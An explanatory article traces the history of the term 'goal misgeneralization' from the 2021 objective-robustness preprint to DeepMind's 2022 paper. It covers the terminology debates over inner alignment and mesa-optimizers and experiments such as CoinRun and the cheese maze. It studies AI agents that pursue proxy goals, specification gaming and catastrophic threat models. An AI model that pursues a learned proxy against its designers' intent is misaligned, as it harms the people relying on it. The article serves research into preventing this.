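# How "goal misgeneralization" got its name: the 2021 objective-robustness preprint and DeepMind's 2022 paper

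## The failure that both papers describe

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system meets a situation unlike those in its training and uses the skills it learned to pursue something its designers did not want. This can happen even when the reward, the numerical score that guided the learning, was correct throughout. The name came into common use in 2022. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had called the failure an "objective robustness failure".

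Three texts cover most of the history. In the May 2021 preprint *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues used the older name and reported what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of the failure, including a video-game agent that runs past the coin it was rewarded for reaching in training. In 2022 Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger published a revised version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Shah, Varma and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind extended the concept to any system that learns, including language models, in their 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*. The two groups knew of each other's work, since the 2021 preprint thanks Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, for guidance and feedback. It remains open how much the works owe to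 one another, whether their definitions cover the same cases, and what became of the idea once laboratories and teachers adopted the term.

### Learning from reward

Most of the early examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a reward function scores the result with a number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network starts out acting more or less at random. When a run of actions brings more reward than usual, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make similar actions more likely, and it repeats this over a very large number of attempts.

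An agent is trained to increase its return, the total of all its rewards with later ones counting for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Because the return includes later rewards, an agent can learn to take actions that bring no reward or a negative one now but lead to a reward many steps later.

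Suppose a company trains a wheeled robot to deliver parcels inside its office building. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the addressee takes the parcel and 0 otherwise. Training lasts some weeks, all on ordinary working days, and the corridors, lifts, furniture and people the robot encounters in that time make up the training environment. The company then stops the learning and puts the robot to work. Everything the robot encounters from then on is part of the test environment, or of deployment if nobody is running a test.

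Practitioners care mainly about how the robot performs after training, and a subfield studies this. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe its aim as producing policies that cope with unseen situations at deployment and avoid overfitting to the particulars of their training environments. They consider this vital for real-world use because real environments are diverse and change unpredictably. A difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later is a distribution shift, and researchers call the new situations "out of distribution".

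### Two ways to fail

After the cleaners wax the floors, the robot's wheels slip, it loses track of its position, and it spends an hour turning in circles in front of the lift. This is a capability generalization failure because the robot no longer does anything competent in the new situation.

On another day the whole department is in the conference room. The robot takes the lift to the right floor, steers around a trolley, finds the desk with the addressee's name on it, holds the parcel out to an empty chair, and leaves. This is an example of goal misgeneralization because all the skills the robot learned in training still work, but its behavior no longer fits the description "hand the parcel to the addressee", though it still fits "bring the parcel to the addressee's desk".

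Handing over the parcel is the intended objective, the thing the designers want and the reward measures. Reaching the desk is the behavioral objective, the goal that best describes what the trained robot does. It is also a proxy, a goal that matches the intended objective in training but can differ from it later. Calling it a "goal" doesn't imply that the robot wants anything. Both papers draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behavior. Their formal definitions differ in ways that matter for hard cases.

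Somebody has to watch what the robot did to know which failure occurred, because it earned 0 both by the lift and at the empty desk. Goal misgeneralization also occurs only in systems that are trained fairly well. Koch and colleagues list as its first precondition a training environment diverse enough to teach robust skills, because an agent without that variety tends to memorize a sequence of moves that stops working as soon as something changes.

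### Why a correct reward does not settle the goal

A robot can learn to seek desks even though the company only ever rewarded it for reaching people. The reward function is right everywhere, including on conference days, but training uses its values only in situations that actually came up, where the two goals may earn exactly the same reward. The table shows four deliveries from the training weeks and one from later.

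| Situation | Where the addressee is | Reward if the robot seeks the addressee | Reward if the robot seeks the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: clear corridor | At the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Training: desk on another floor | At the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Training: chairs block the short route | At the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Training: desk moved to a new room | At the desk, in the new room | 1 | 1 |
| Later: department meeting | In the conference room | 1 | 0 |

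In the four training rows, a desk-seeking robot and a person-seeking robot take the parcel to the same place and collect the same reward, so the reward does not shift the parameters toward one goal over the other. The company added variety, the obvious remedy, by moving the desk in the fourth row, but the addressee moved with it. The robot therefore learned a little more about navigation and nothing about which goal to have.

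Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define this pattern precisely. They call a situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, as in the first four rows. The meeting day is "distinguishing" because some policy that is best for the proxy does badly by the intended goal. The definition does not require the converse, that every policy best for the intended goal is also best for the proxy, because it only matters whether training ever penalizes a system for following the proxy.

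The two policies' rewards in training do not have to be identical. Say the addressee is away from the desk in 1 of every 100 training deliveries. Ignoring the discount γ, a perfect person-seeker then averages 1.00 per delivery and a perfect desk-seeker 0.99. Training stops when a policy is good enough, and if that means within 0.01 of the best possible average, the desk-seeker passes. In a building where nearly everyone is away from their desks, its average falls to nearly zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that always follows the proxy can count as successfully trained when the situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal make up a share of training no larger than the tolerated shortfall. The theorem shows that training *can* end this way, but not how likely that is, because it leaves out the tendencies that make a network learn one thing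 sooner than another.

The broader name for the condition is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to the whole process that produces a trained model. The process is underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting point. The models matched on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

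They distinguished this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favor the wrong answer. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, so a classifier that reads the ink may score better in training than one that ignores it. The delivery robot's training did not favor going to desks in this way, since a robot with the right goal would have scored just as well. However, D'Amour and colleagues studied models that predict labels, so their evidence is more about ambiguity in training than about goals.

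Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's parameters that both perform well in training but behave differently afterwards. They attribute which one the network ends up with to chance, such as the random starting point, and to inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others. Koch and colleagues suggest that a system is more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy is simpler than the intended objective, easier to predict, or encountered more often than the rare event that brings reward. Desks do well on all three counts because they stand still and carry name plates, whereas people turn their backs, change their hair and walk about. These factors are plausible, but the preprint calls for more experiments on them.

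The ambiguity also separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a flawed reward or instruction without doing what the designers wanted. If the company had mistakenly paid the robot for leaving parcels on desks, the robot would have dropped its parcel on the empty desk on the day of the meeting and collected full reward. In the case described above, the robot gets 0. That reward is correct, but it comes too late to affect what the robot learned. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's plain-language account of its paper, centers on the point that a correct specification rules out specification gaming but not goal misgeneralization.

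### Why the authors thought the wrong goal was worse

A robot that offers a parcel to an empty chair is less of a nuisance than one that blocks the lift. The case for worrying more about goal misgeneralization than about incompetence is about more capable systems. Koch and colleagues argue that incompetence can cause only accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to brake. But an agent that capably pursues an incorrect objective "can leverage its capabilities to visit arbitrarily ...", and it grows more dangerous as it grows more capable.

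A result in the DeepMind paper is a small, measured example of this argument. In a simulated world, an agent earned points for visiting colored spheres in the right order and lost points for visiting them in the wrong order. In training, it learned to follow a partner that visited them in the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skillfully and accumulated negative reward. An agent with no skill, standing still or wandering at random, would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the trained agent's competence made its score worse.

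Koch and colleagues draw the contrast too sharply when they treat the damage from incompetence as bounded. Brake failures kill people, and an incompetent controller in a chemical plant could kill a great many. Still, accidents from incompetence should become rarer as skill improves, while harm from a wrong goal has no such reason to shrink. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, show how that harm could even grow. They imagine an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the outcomes of actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the scoring component has a systematic bias, they also yield better plans for reaching the wrong outcome. Engineers who respond to every failure by making the system more capable would then reduce accidents from incompetence but worsen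 the harm from a wrong goal, so they have a practical reason to find out which problem they have.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains a mathematical counterpart to the words "arbitrarily bad". In its model, a person values several attributes, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources mean that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's overall welfare must fall below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. One of its examples is a recommendation system that optimizes advertising revenue and quality of engagement but leaves out diversity of content and community well-being. In that example, total welfare rises for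 a while, levels off, and then drops.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and is useless but harmless. A robot far more capable than any human, set to maximize a randomly chosen objective, would reshape the world to score highly on that objective, probably leaving no place for people. Under their conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something of value.

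Both sets of theorems concern an objective that somebody gave the machine, as in specification gaming. Extending them to a goal that a system learned by itself seems reasonable for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose argument depends on what the objective leaves out and hardly at all on where it came from. The extension needs more checking for Marklund and colleagues, who assume that the machine's objective carries no additional information about its environment once we know what the designer wants. A delivery robot that seeks desks because its addressees always sat at them has a goal that its environment helped to shape, so the assumption may well fail for exactly the systems that Koch and Shah had in mind.

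## Objective robustness and the 2021 dispute over terms

Researchers had described goal misgeneralization and were disagreeing about what to call it before Koch and colleagues tried to produce it in an experiment. The terms in their 2021 preprint developed over the preceding three years, in two long papers and a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want.

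### The reward-result gap

Leike and colleagues came close to the idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They planned to train one model to predict what a user would approve of, then use it as the reward function for training an agent. The reward model might fail to capture what the user wants, but even if it were correct, the agent might not learn to do what it rewards. They called this second problem the reward-result gap.

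Their definition relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for behavior that earns a high return under a given reward function. In the simplest version of the inverse problem, an observer assumes that the agent behaves optimally and searches for a reward function under which no other policy would earn more. Someone who watched the delivery robot for a week could rule out a reward for staying near the charging point, because the robot keeps leaving it. A reward for reaching the addressee and a reward for reaching the desk would both remain possible, as would a reward of 0 for everything, since all behavior is then equally good.

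The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that *perfect* inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Leike and colleagues described that function as the one "the agent *seems* to be optimizing". Perfect learning here is an idealization in which the observer recovers the right function.

They knew that a correct reward does not guarantee the right behavior, but they grouped together different causes. Rewards may be too rare or the wrong size, training may stall, the agent may explore too little, or the world may change after training. The robot spinning on the waxed floor and the robot at the empty desk both have a reward-result gap, so the term does not distinguish a capability generalization failure from goal misgeneralization.

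### Learned optimizers and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) focused on one possible cause. It defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a design that would do this was run by the cap's designer and not by the cap.

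A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues called it the base optimizer, and they called the criterion it uses, such as the expected return, the base objective. The trained network might also run a search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and the criterion that guides its search is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training, not one that a programmer wrote.

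They illustrated this with evolution, but warned that the analogy would not hold up if examined closely. Evolution selects organisms for genetic fitness, but it produced human brains that plan toward other goals, which is why some people decide not to have children.

In this scheme, outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A failure of inner alignment is therefore a gap between what training rewarded and what it produced, caused by the trained model searching with the wrong criterion.

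Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training, a reward for reaching anything red would give the same scores. The agent then faces a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go to the blue doors, or it might go just as reliably to the red objects, in which case "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

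The agent in the maze example doesn't have to be running a search, though. An agent that had only learned to steer toward red patches could fail in the same way, and an observer couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them fail. Hubinger and colleagues had a term that covers both kinds, the behavioral objective, which they defined, as Leike and colleagues had, through perfect inverse reinforcement learning. In a footnote, they conceded that it was unclear whether running a search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Their description of the failure thus covered more systems than their definition of inner alignment did.

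### Two dimensions of robustness

Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) offered a framing that fits the broader description. He had developed it with Skalse, van Merwijk and Hubinger during their work on learned optimization, but it had no natural place in the resulting paper. He started by observing that mesa-optimization is a kind of robustness problem. Training selects a mesa-optimizer for its performance on the base objective, so Mikulik expected it to do well on the training distribution, but it might not do well elsewhere.

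The usual way to study that question is to measure how far performance falls in new conditions, which places every system on a single scale from fragile to robust. Mikulik's framing uses two dimensions. Capability robustness is whether the system stays competent, and alignment robustness is whether it still pursues what its designers want. The delivery robot lacked capability robustness on the waxed floor and alignment robustness at the empty desk. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* covered *2-D Robustness* on 30 September 2019 under the heading "Decomposing robustness into capability robustness and alignment robustness".

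### Hubinger's diagram

Meanwhile, the meaning of "inner alignment" was changing. One coauthor of the 2019 paper admitted in a forum exchange that people, himself included, had started using the paper's terms for systems that might not be optimizers. In 2020 Hubinger tried to settle the terminology in a post called *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which supplied the term "objective robustness". He gave these definitions:

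| Term | What can have the property | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | An agent | The best policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned |
| Outer alignment | A training objective | Every model that performs perfectly on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned |
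| Objective robustness | An agent | The best policy for its behavioral objective is aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioral objective even out of distribution |
| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimizer | The best policy for its mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective |

Hubinger arranged the terms in a diagram whose arrows mean "if you solve these, you have solved that". Inner alignment, at the bottom, leads to objective robustness because a mesa-optimizer's behavior should reflect its mesa-objective. Objective robustness and outer alignment together lead to intent alignment, since the reward then measures the right thing and the agent pursues what the reward measures. Intent alignment and capability robustness together lead to impact alignment, since the agent then has a good objective and the skill to achieve it.

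The arrows run in only one direction. A delivery robot that acts on learned reflexes and does not plan can be objective robust without being inner aligned, because inner alignment applies only to mesa-optimizers. So under Hubinger's definitions, the general failure in which capabilities generalize but the objective does not is a failure of objective robustness, and inner misalignment is one way it can happen.

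Readers found several weak points. One reader noted that a model could score perfectly on any finite training set by memorizing the answers, and that nobody would call that model intent aligned. Hubinger replied that he meant perfect performance on every input the model ever receives, including in deployment. This makes outer alignment a very demanding standard, because the objective has to be right even in situations nobody has thought of yet.

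Another reader asked about a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. If her objective is good, the diagram implies that she lacks capability robustness, but it is hard to say in what sense she does. Edouard Harris doubted that objective robustness was a separate concept. He argued that if we treat the human designer as the base optimizer for the entire system, the relation between designer and agent is itself a case of inner alignment, one level up. Hubinger accepted that this view was valid but did not find it helpful, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, isn't an agent with its own aims.

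Shah's objection mattered most. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, more data and larger models, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. He therefore preferred not to separate the two as sharply as Hubinger did.

### Shah's "bad generalization"

Shah was also moving away from the older view of AI risk that much of this vocabulary is based on. One of his earlier papers was motivated by the idea that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the best average score on some fixed measure of value. In December 2020, he said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that he no longer agreed with that idea.

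He presented an alternative in a talk scheduled for an online meetup on 14 February 2021. In the announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, he described a threat model as a story of how we get from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A researcher with a good threat model can ask whether any piece of work makes that story less likely to come true.

In the slides for his talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divided a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. He thought existing accounts usually had only one of the two. The story of the utility maximizer explains why such a machine would seek power, survival and resources, but not why anyone would end up building one. Accounts based on deep reinforcement learning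 or language models describe a plausible route to powerful systems but don't explain what would go wrong.

In his own threat model, which he called "bad generalization", neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. Then something about the world changes (his example was a pandemic). The system adapts using its general reasoning, so it continues to have a large impact, but it no longer does what we want.

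This is goal misgeneralization on a large scale, and it requires neither a mesa-optimizer nor an explicit objective inside the network. That affects which remedies look promising. The remedies Shah listed for a utility maximizer were giving it the right utility function or designing it not to maximize. For bad generalization, he listed training on the right objective, inspecting networks to check that they have learned the right concepts, searching for cases where they generalize badly, choosing data and architectures that favor the desired generalization, and having the system fall back on a safe policy when it detects unfamiliar conditions. He thought it more likely than not that powerful AI would come from networks trained on diverse data, but he called this debatable and said the field still had no compelling threat models.

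### Two framings

By the time the preprint appeared, Hubinger and Shah divided the subject differently. On 23 June 2021 Koch and colleagues published a companion discussion of the terminology on the Alignment Forum, with feedback from both men. They called Hubinger's approach objective-focused and Shah's generalization-focused, and traced Shah's to his comments and another of his presentations, "Generalization > Utility". They also cited Shah's bad-generalization threat model as a description of exactly the kind of failure that concerned them.

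| | Objective-focused | Generalization-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the model have the right objective? | How will the model behave out of distribution? |
| Outer alignment is a property of | The training objective alone | The objective, data, training setup and model together |
| Outer alignment requires | That every model performing perfectly on the objective, in all situations, be intent aligned | That the model behave as desired on the training distribution |
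| What remains to solve | Making the model pursue that objective, even out of distribution | Making the model behave acceptably out of distribution, and never catastrophically |

The same reward can count as outer aligned under one meaning of "outer alignment" but not the other. On the objective-focused account, the mistaken reward for leaving parcels on desks is not outer aligned, because a robot that performed perfectly on it would still leave parcels on empty desks. On the generalization-focused account, the training was outer aligned, because it produced the right behavior throughout the training weeks, and the trouble on the meeting day is a failure of robustness.

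Koch and colleagues thought the generalization-focused meaning was better suited to building aligned systems. Developers can check how a model behaves in training, but they cannot check what reward a function would assign in every possible situation, and the rewards it would assign outside training do not shape the model anyway. A commenter on a later post, *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)*, raised the same objection to Hubinger's scheme and suggested that a model's behavior outside training could be determined either by enough data and suitable inductive biases or by inner-alignment techniques that supply the information the reward cannot.

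A participant in another forum exchange showed how mixing the two approaches can miss a failure. An agent trains in a grid world without lava, and its reward function mistakenly gives +100 for stepping on lava. After training, the agent encounters lava and walks into it. If outer alignment concerns only the training distribution and inner alignment means only doing well by the reward function, the agent is aligned in both senses. The generalization-focused approach counts this as a failure because it judges behavior in new situations by whether people would accept it, regardless of the reward.

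Koch and colleagues granted that the objective-focused approach is still useful if future systems plan flexibly toward goals represented inside them and researchers learn to read those goals. But if powerful systems turn out to be complicated mixtures of rules of thumb that happened to work in training, asking about their "objectives" would do little to help predict their behavior.

### The argument that the split collapses

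Koch and colleagues had a more basic complaint, which also affects the name they gave their own results. If we take the definitions literally, capability robustness and objective robustness cannot come apart. Their argument has the following steps:

1. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioral objective, even out of distribution.
2. Its behavioral objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning recovers from its behavior, given unlimited data.
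3. If the method makes no allowance for mistakes, it assumes that everything the agent does is the best way to pursue its objective.
4. The recovered objective is therefore one on which the agent performs as well as possible in every situation.
5. So every agent is capability robust, and every robustness failure is a failure of objective robustness.

An objective of the kind that the fourth step needs always exists. Let π(s) be the action that the agent takes in situation s, and define the reward for taking action a in situation s as

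R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step, so its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 10, and no policy could earn more. Turning in circles on the waxed floor is therefore optimal under this reward, and the delivery robot counts as fully competent at pursuing an odd goal.

Hubinger and colleagues noted this in 2019, writing that even a brick or a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a brick or a bottle cap, and that knowing it is "neither interesting nor useful". A further conclusion in the 2021 discussion was that a complete behavioral objective would make talk of alignment unnecessary, because anyone who knows what a system would do in every situation already knows whether it is safe.

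Koch and colleagues considered three solutions. In the first, the observer allows for mistakes, so the recovered objective describes what the agent is *trying* to do. An agent could then fail at its own objective, but somebody would have to decide whether a behavior is a mistake or an odd preference. A robot that scrapes along the left-hand wall may be bad at steering or may have learned to seek contact with walls, and an observer can't tell which from its path alone.

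The observer could instead use only some observations, such as those from the training weeks, but the goal would again be underspecified because the person-seeking and desk-seeking goals both fit them. Or we could measure capability against the base objective rather than the agent's own. Every incompetent agent would then fail on objective robustness too, because the objective that best fits its behavior differs from the base objective.

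The argument is sound against the formal definition. But in a footnote to his 2020 post, Hubinger explained that by the best policy for an agent's behavioral objective he meant, mainly in an intuitive sense, what the agent would do if it never made mistakes. On that reading, an agent *can* fall short of its own objective, so the third step does not hold. However, he had no procedure for distinguishing mistakes from goals based on behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning had seemed to provide one but did not.

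### A spectrum, and the replies

Koch and colleagues concluded that the problem of robustness does not divide cleanly into two kinds of failure, at least until researchers understand how a model represents its objectives internally. They instead proposed a spectrum, with cases in which the model's capabilities fail to generalize at one end and cases in which its "objective" (their quotation marks) fails to at the other. They acknowledged that one could describe the agent in their coin experiment as lacking the capability to pursue coins, but they found it more natural to say that it could robustly avoid obstacles and get through levels, and that its goal was to reach the end.

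Deciding which description is more natural takes judgment. In a reply to Mikulik, Alignment Forum user William_S had suggested a measurement. Researchers would infer a reward function from a system's behavior in new conditions, train a fresh system to do equally well on that reward, and count the training steps it needed. Finding the right desk in an unfamiliar building would take many more steps to learn than turning in circles. But the proposal depends on inferring a sensible reward. With the all-purpose reward R above, a long list of arbitrary actions could also take many steps to learn, and the count would then measure how hard the behavior is to copy.

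Koch and colleagues kept the term "objective robustness" because many readers associated "inner misalignment" strictly with mesa-optimizers. The team had not demonstrated mesa-optimization and did not want to imply that it had. But they were not fully satisfied with their terminology and said they hoped to reopen the discussion.

Shah replied that he strongly preferred the generalization-focused framing. He added that his preference was not independent evidence for it, because its description came from his own presentations and comments and from his conversations with the authors. Another commenter wanted "inner alignment failure" to cover all objective robustness failures and "mesa-optimization failure" to name the narrower kind. This would leave open whether the remaining failures could be catastrophic. In July, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* offered another option, defining intent alignment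 through the mesa-objective. Objective robustness then no longer has a place in the objective-focused scheme, and the post suggested that the concept fits better in the generalization-focused one.

A third commenter on the June discussion pressed the collapse argument, saying that every robustness failure seemed open to interpretation as an objective robustness failure and asking for an example of a capability failure that was not one. Elsewhere on the forum, a researcher answered much the same question with the example of robots that plan by search, using a reward function that engineers write by hand. In an unfamiliar setting, such a robot may do badly by that function because finding a good plan is too hard for its search algorithm. An observer who assumed that the robot was planning perfectly would infer a different reward function, and would be wrong, since the actual one is in the code.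 The researcher added that people often distinguish incompetence from bad intent in one another, and that experiments such as further training can help to do so with AI systems.

The planning robot shows that an agent can fail at an objective it really has. But this case is easier to judge because the robot's engineers know its objective before they see any behavior. Nobody has that knowledge about a network that learned its goal in training, so Koch and colleagues had to argue from what their agents did when the coin was not in its usual place.

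## The 2021 experiments and what they showed

In each of their four experiments, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in a game where pursuing a proxy earned as much reward as pursuing the intended objective, or nearly as much. They then changed the game so that the two goals required different behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues kept the four experiments, altering one, and added measurements of what the agents had learned.

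### The common setup

The games come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style video games. A program generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing moves. The agent sees the game as a small color image.

Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The network had no memory, so it chose each action from the current picture alone. Each agent then played the changed game without further training.

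| Experiment | Game in training | Game in the test | What the agent did | Proxy inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often past the coin | Move right |
| Maze with a fixed corner | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner | Reach the top right corner |
| Maze with color and shape | A yellow line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem | Reach the yellow object |
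| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests | Collect keys |

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Touching the coin ends the level. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When Koch and colleagues put it in random reachable places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, picking up the coin only if it happened to run into it. For comparison, the conference slides by Langosco and colleagues show a capability generalization failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

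The team also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. Goal misgeneralization was already much rarer at 2% (2,000 of 100,000 levels), and larger shares reduced it further. One reader of the 2021 graph estimated that it had fallen to a third at 2%. Shah and colleagues, who later replicated CoinRun, also found that a wider range of coin positions in training helped. Procgen's varied layouts and obstacles had not prevented the failure because the coin's position never varied with them.

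Agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often. The same reader guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough but did not yet have the skill to do anything more complicated.

Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. To interpret the failure rates, we need to know how often an agent that ignored the coin would fail. Its failure rate would be below 100%, because it would still hit some coins that lay in its path. The researchers measured this baseline by recording how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

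Even the agent trained with 0% random coins failed less often than the blind baseline. As an invented example, say the blind agent misses the coin in 60 of 100 levels and the trained agent misses it in 50. Seeing the coin must then have changed the outcome in at least 10 levels, so the trained agent does not wholly ignore it. But this doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin, because an agent that merely jumped differently near an unfamiliar object could also collect a few more coins.

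Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in *CoinRun*, a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while the random policy collected it in 55.50%. They thought the difference of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. The random policy has neither that skill nor any response to the coin, so this comparison can't separate their effects, but testing the trained agent with an invisible coin can. They also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

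### What the actor and the critic learned

The network PPO trains has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible action, and the critic estimates the return the agent will get from its current situation. During training, if an action leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely. After training, the actor alone controls the agent. The two outputs share the layers that process the picture, so one might expect them to reflect the same goal.

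Koch and colleagues first examined the critic with tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and others of a CoinRun agent whose critic appeared to assign value to the coin. When the team put the coin in random places, the same published agent also ran past it, and the tools generally no longer showed the coin raising the critic's estimate. In one run that the team followed from start to finish, the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than when it saw the coin.

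A reader who knew the tools well agreed in the forum discussion that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but found several weaknesses in the evidence about the critic:

- The published agent had trained on an older version of CoinRun that looks slightly different, so the test changed more than the coin's position.
- The team used the changed levels both to choose which patterns of network activity to study and to measure their effect on the critic. A pattern that responds to coins could still have had some effect but been too weak to make the selection.
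- If the coin did matter less to the critic, the cause might be early in the network, where it might no longer detect the coin, or later, where the detection might no longer raise the estimate.
- The tools illustrate each pattern with its most extreme examples, so coins can fill the illustrations even when the pattern gives them little weight.

Langosco and colleagues replaced the single run with a much larger sample (n = 950) and found that the critic had learned to value the end of the level. The coin did not affect its estimates.

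In an ordinary level, an agent that always moves right behaves the same as one that seeks the end wall. To find out which the actor had learned to do, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it in all 114 trials, which showed that the actor had learned to move right. The critic had instead learned to value the end wall.

The disagreement between the actor and the critic makes it harder to say that the network has a goal. Someone who inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. In training, the wall, the coin and the end of the level were always together, so the critic could predict reward from proximity to the wall while the actor could simply move right. "The agent's goal" is therefore shorthand for what the actor does, and researchers may not find the same goal in other parts of the network.

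### The cheese in the corner

The first maze experiment follows a suggestion by Hubinger. A mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed the cheese, so training now favored looking for it. As the region grew, the agents became better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. This is an experimental counterpart to the desk-seeking robot that passed training despite missing 1 delivery in 100.

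Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied one of these agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They ran it in 10,000 mazes with the cheese in any position and kept the roughly 5,000 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the mouse came to a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

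The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so neither "its goal is the corner" nor "its goal is the cheese" describes this agent well. Using three distances measured in the maze, Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they allowed for the number of steps along the path. Cheese just behind a wall is near in a straight line but may be a long walk away, so the mouse seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows.

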